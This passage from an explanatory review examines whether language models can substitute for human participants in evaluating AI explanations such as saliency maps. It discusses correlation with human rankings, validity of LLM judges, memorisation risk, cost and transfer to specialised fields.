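| Edit training data to improve a diabetes model | Facts about data and model, then data only, then model only | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
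| Rate their willingness to make changes to get a loan | Smaller changes | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

The results clearly favour agreement between models and people, but the individual correlations are coarse. Three of the studies had only three conditions. Without ties, two rankings of three conditions can only have a correlation of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random ranking has a 50% chance of a positive one. A correlation of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions are swapped. Agreement from 13 or 14 models is stronger evidence than agreement from one, although models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

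The human rankings are also uncertain. In the study on learning a rule, people's accuracy was 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, and a different group might have produced a different order. Kenny and colleagues treat the published order as fixed, so their intervals reflect only how much the models' answers vary.

The diabetes study is the only one of the five whose original participants were professionals, 70 people working in healthcare. For nine of the 14 models, the data cannot rule out a correlation of zero or below, and two capable models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, had correlations of −0.50. The researchers had a language model review 420 of the attempts, and it found that 21% contradicted the figures in the prompt. Clinicians also make mistakes, but there is no reason to expect them to make the same ones as the models.

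The income study is the most relevant to saliency maps because one condition included LIME scores. People did worse with the AI's prediction and these scores than on their own, and several language models showed the same drop. The original researchers had also run a text version of the experiment, in which participants guessed someone's profession from a biography. The language models were so accurate on this task without help that explanations could add little, and Kenny and colleagues left it out of their main results. This seriously limits the use of language models to evaluate token-level maps, which explain text. Hiding the meaning of the classes, as Poché and colleagues did, could make the task harder for the language model, but it would then no longer be the task people face.

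The surrogates also received the LIME scores as numbers, so the experiment could not reproduce people's misreading of colours and would have given the same result for a good display and a bad one. *XAI-Arena*, too, compared its judge with people mainly on text. Many current models accept images, so researchers could show them the coloured map. To stand in for people, the models would have to misread it the same way, and nobody appears to have tested whether they do.

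### More answers and different answers

Kenny and colleagues calculated how many answers a surrogate study needs. With 100 answers per condition, a model recovered on average 93% of the pairwise orders it gave with the full data, and with 300 it recovered 97%. These figures measure how consistent a model is with itself, and a model with the wrong ranking also becomes more consistent as it gives more answers.

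A thousand answers from one model are also different from answers by a thousand people. The variation in a human study has two sources:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance within people} + \text{variance between people}$$

The same person can give different answers on different occasions, and some people understand an explanation that others do not. Asking one model repeatedly produces the first kind of variation, but Kenny and colleagues note that this doesn't establish that the model has reproduced the second. A model that matches the average human response could still hide a split like the one Baer and colleagues found between participants who worked out the rule and those who never did.

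Using several models might add some variety, but the models may not differ from one another in the ways people do. Arunkumar had six language models read explanations of denied requests and choose which facts they would change. When the explanation gave every reason for the denial, the share of choices that addressed all of them ranged from 11% for one model to 96% for another. Whether the explanation looks useful could therefore depend on which model stands in for people. Arunkumar states that these results are not evidence about how people read explanations.

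### What agreement with people proves

Every result in favour of these substitutes has so far come from comparing them with people or, in Arunkumar's case, with an exact answer. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper on LLM judges, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) examine what the comparison with people can prove. They distinguish reliability (a measurement gives consistent results when repeated) from validity (it measures what it is supposed to). A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many is reliable but not valid.

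Language models do well on reliability. When Kenny and colleagues slightly reworded the prompts for GPT-5 mini, its most common answer stayed the same in 148 of 150 cases. Anyone can rerun an open model years later, but a company may change or withdraw a model it offers only online.

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by showing that its ratings correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may not be valid themselves. Their example is a widely used set of rated summaries, for which annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later papers used the same ratings to validate LLM judges, but some gave the judge a different definition of fluency, or none, and a scale of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. It is unclear what a high correlation shows when the judge and the annotators had different instructions.

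The objection is even stronger for faithfulness, because people can't see whether an explanation is faithful. In *XAI-Arena*, the judge's faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.80 with the human ratings and at −0.13 with the deletion test. The first figure comes from only four explanations, but more would not have resolved the conflict. Agreement with people who are guessing shows only that the judge guesses in a similar way. The objection is weaker for clarity, since readers can tell whether an explanation is clear to them, whatever the model computed.

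Testing language models against published studies has a further problem, because those studies may be in the models' training data. A model that had memorised the results could repeat them and still fail on an explanation that nobody has tested. When Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the results of the film study, which dates from 2000, its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.21), which makes simple memorisation less likely. They did not report the same check for the other 13 models.

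### Cost and progress

Despite these doubts, using a language model makes many more comparisons possible. GPT-5.4 produced about 138,000 ratings for *XAI-Arena*, while the 48 people produced 2,304 and received £6.50 each, or £312 in total. At that rate, matching GPT-5.4 would take almost 2,900 people and nearly £19,000. Few research groups would spend that on an initial evaluation of hundreds of combinations of models and methods, so without a language model as judge, most of those combinations would go unevaluated.

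The same figures show that a small study with lay people is cheap. Szymanski and colleagues paid each of their experts $75, which is still affordable for 20 people, but someone also has to find the experts and persuade them to take part. Using an LLM judge therefore saves the most money and effort when it replaces experts, though an LLM judge has agreed less with experts than with lay people.

Language models are also getting better at standing in for human evaluators, though not steadily. Over Kenny and colleagues' five studies, Gemma 3 27B had an average correlation of 0.31, and the newer Gemma 4 31B had 0.60. But the best of the 14 models was the small GPT-5 mini, at 0.88, while the later GPT-5.5 had 0.71. The intervals around these figures overlap widely. Greater ability can even be a drawback, because a model that solves the task unaided can't be used to test whether an explanation would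 have helped someone who needed it.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues, Kenny and colleagues, and Arunkumar do not claim that their models replace people. Kenny and colleagues suggest using surrogates to narrow a list of candidates, then piloting the best ones with human participants. This is sensible if the candidates are very different, for example if one shows word scores and another shows similar cases. It is riskier for two saliency methods, because people's results may differ by a few points and the surrogate could discard the better one.

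Evidence that a model can stand in for human evaluators in one field may not hold in another. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that PASTA may not carry over to fields with their own specialised meanings, and its training data contain no judgments about X-rays, for example. A hospital that wanted a language model to choose saliency maps for its radiologists would first need to know how well radiologists perform with some of those maps, so that it could check whether the model ranks the maps in the same order.
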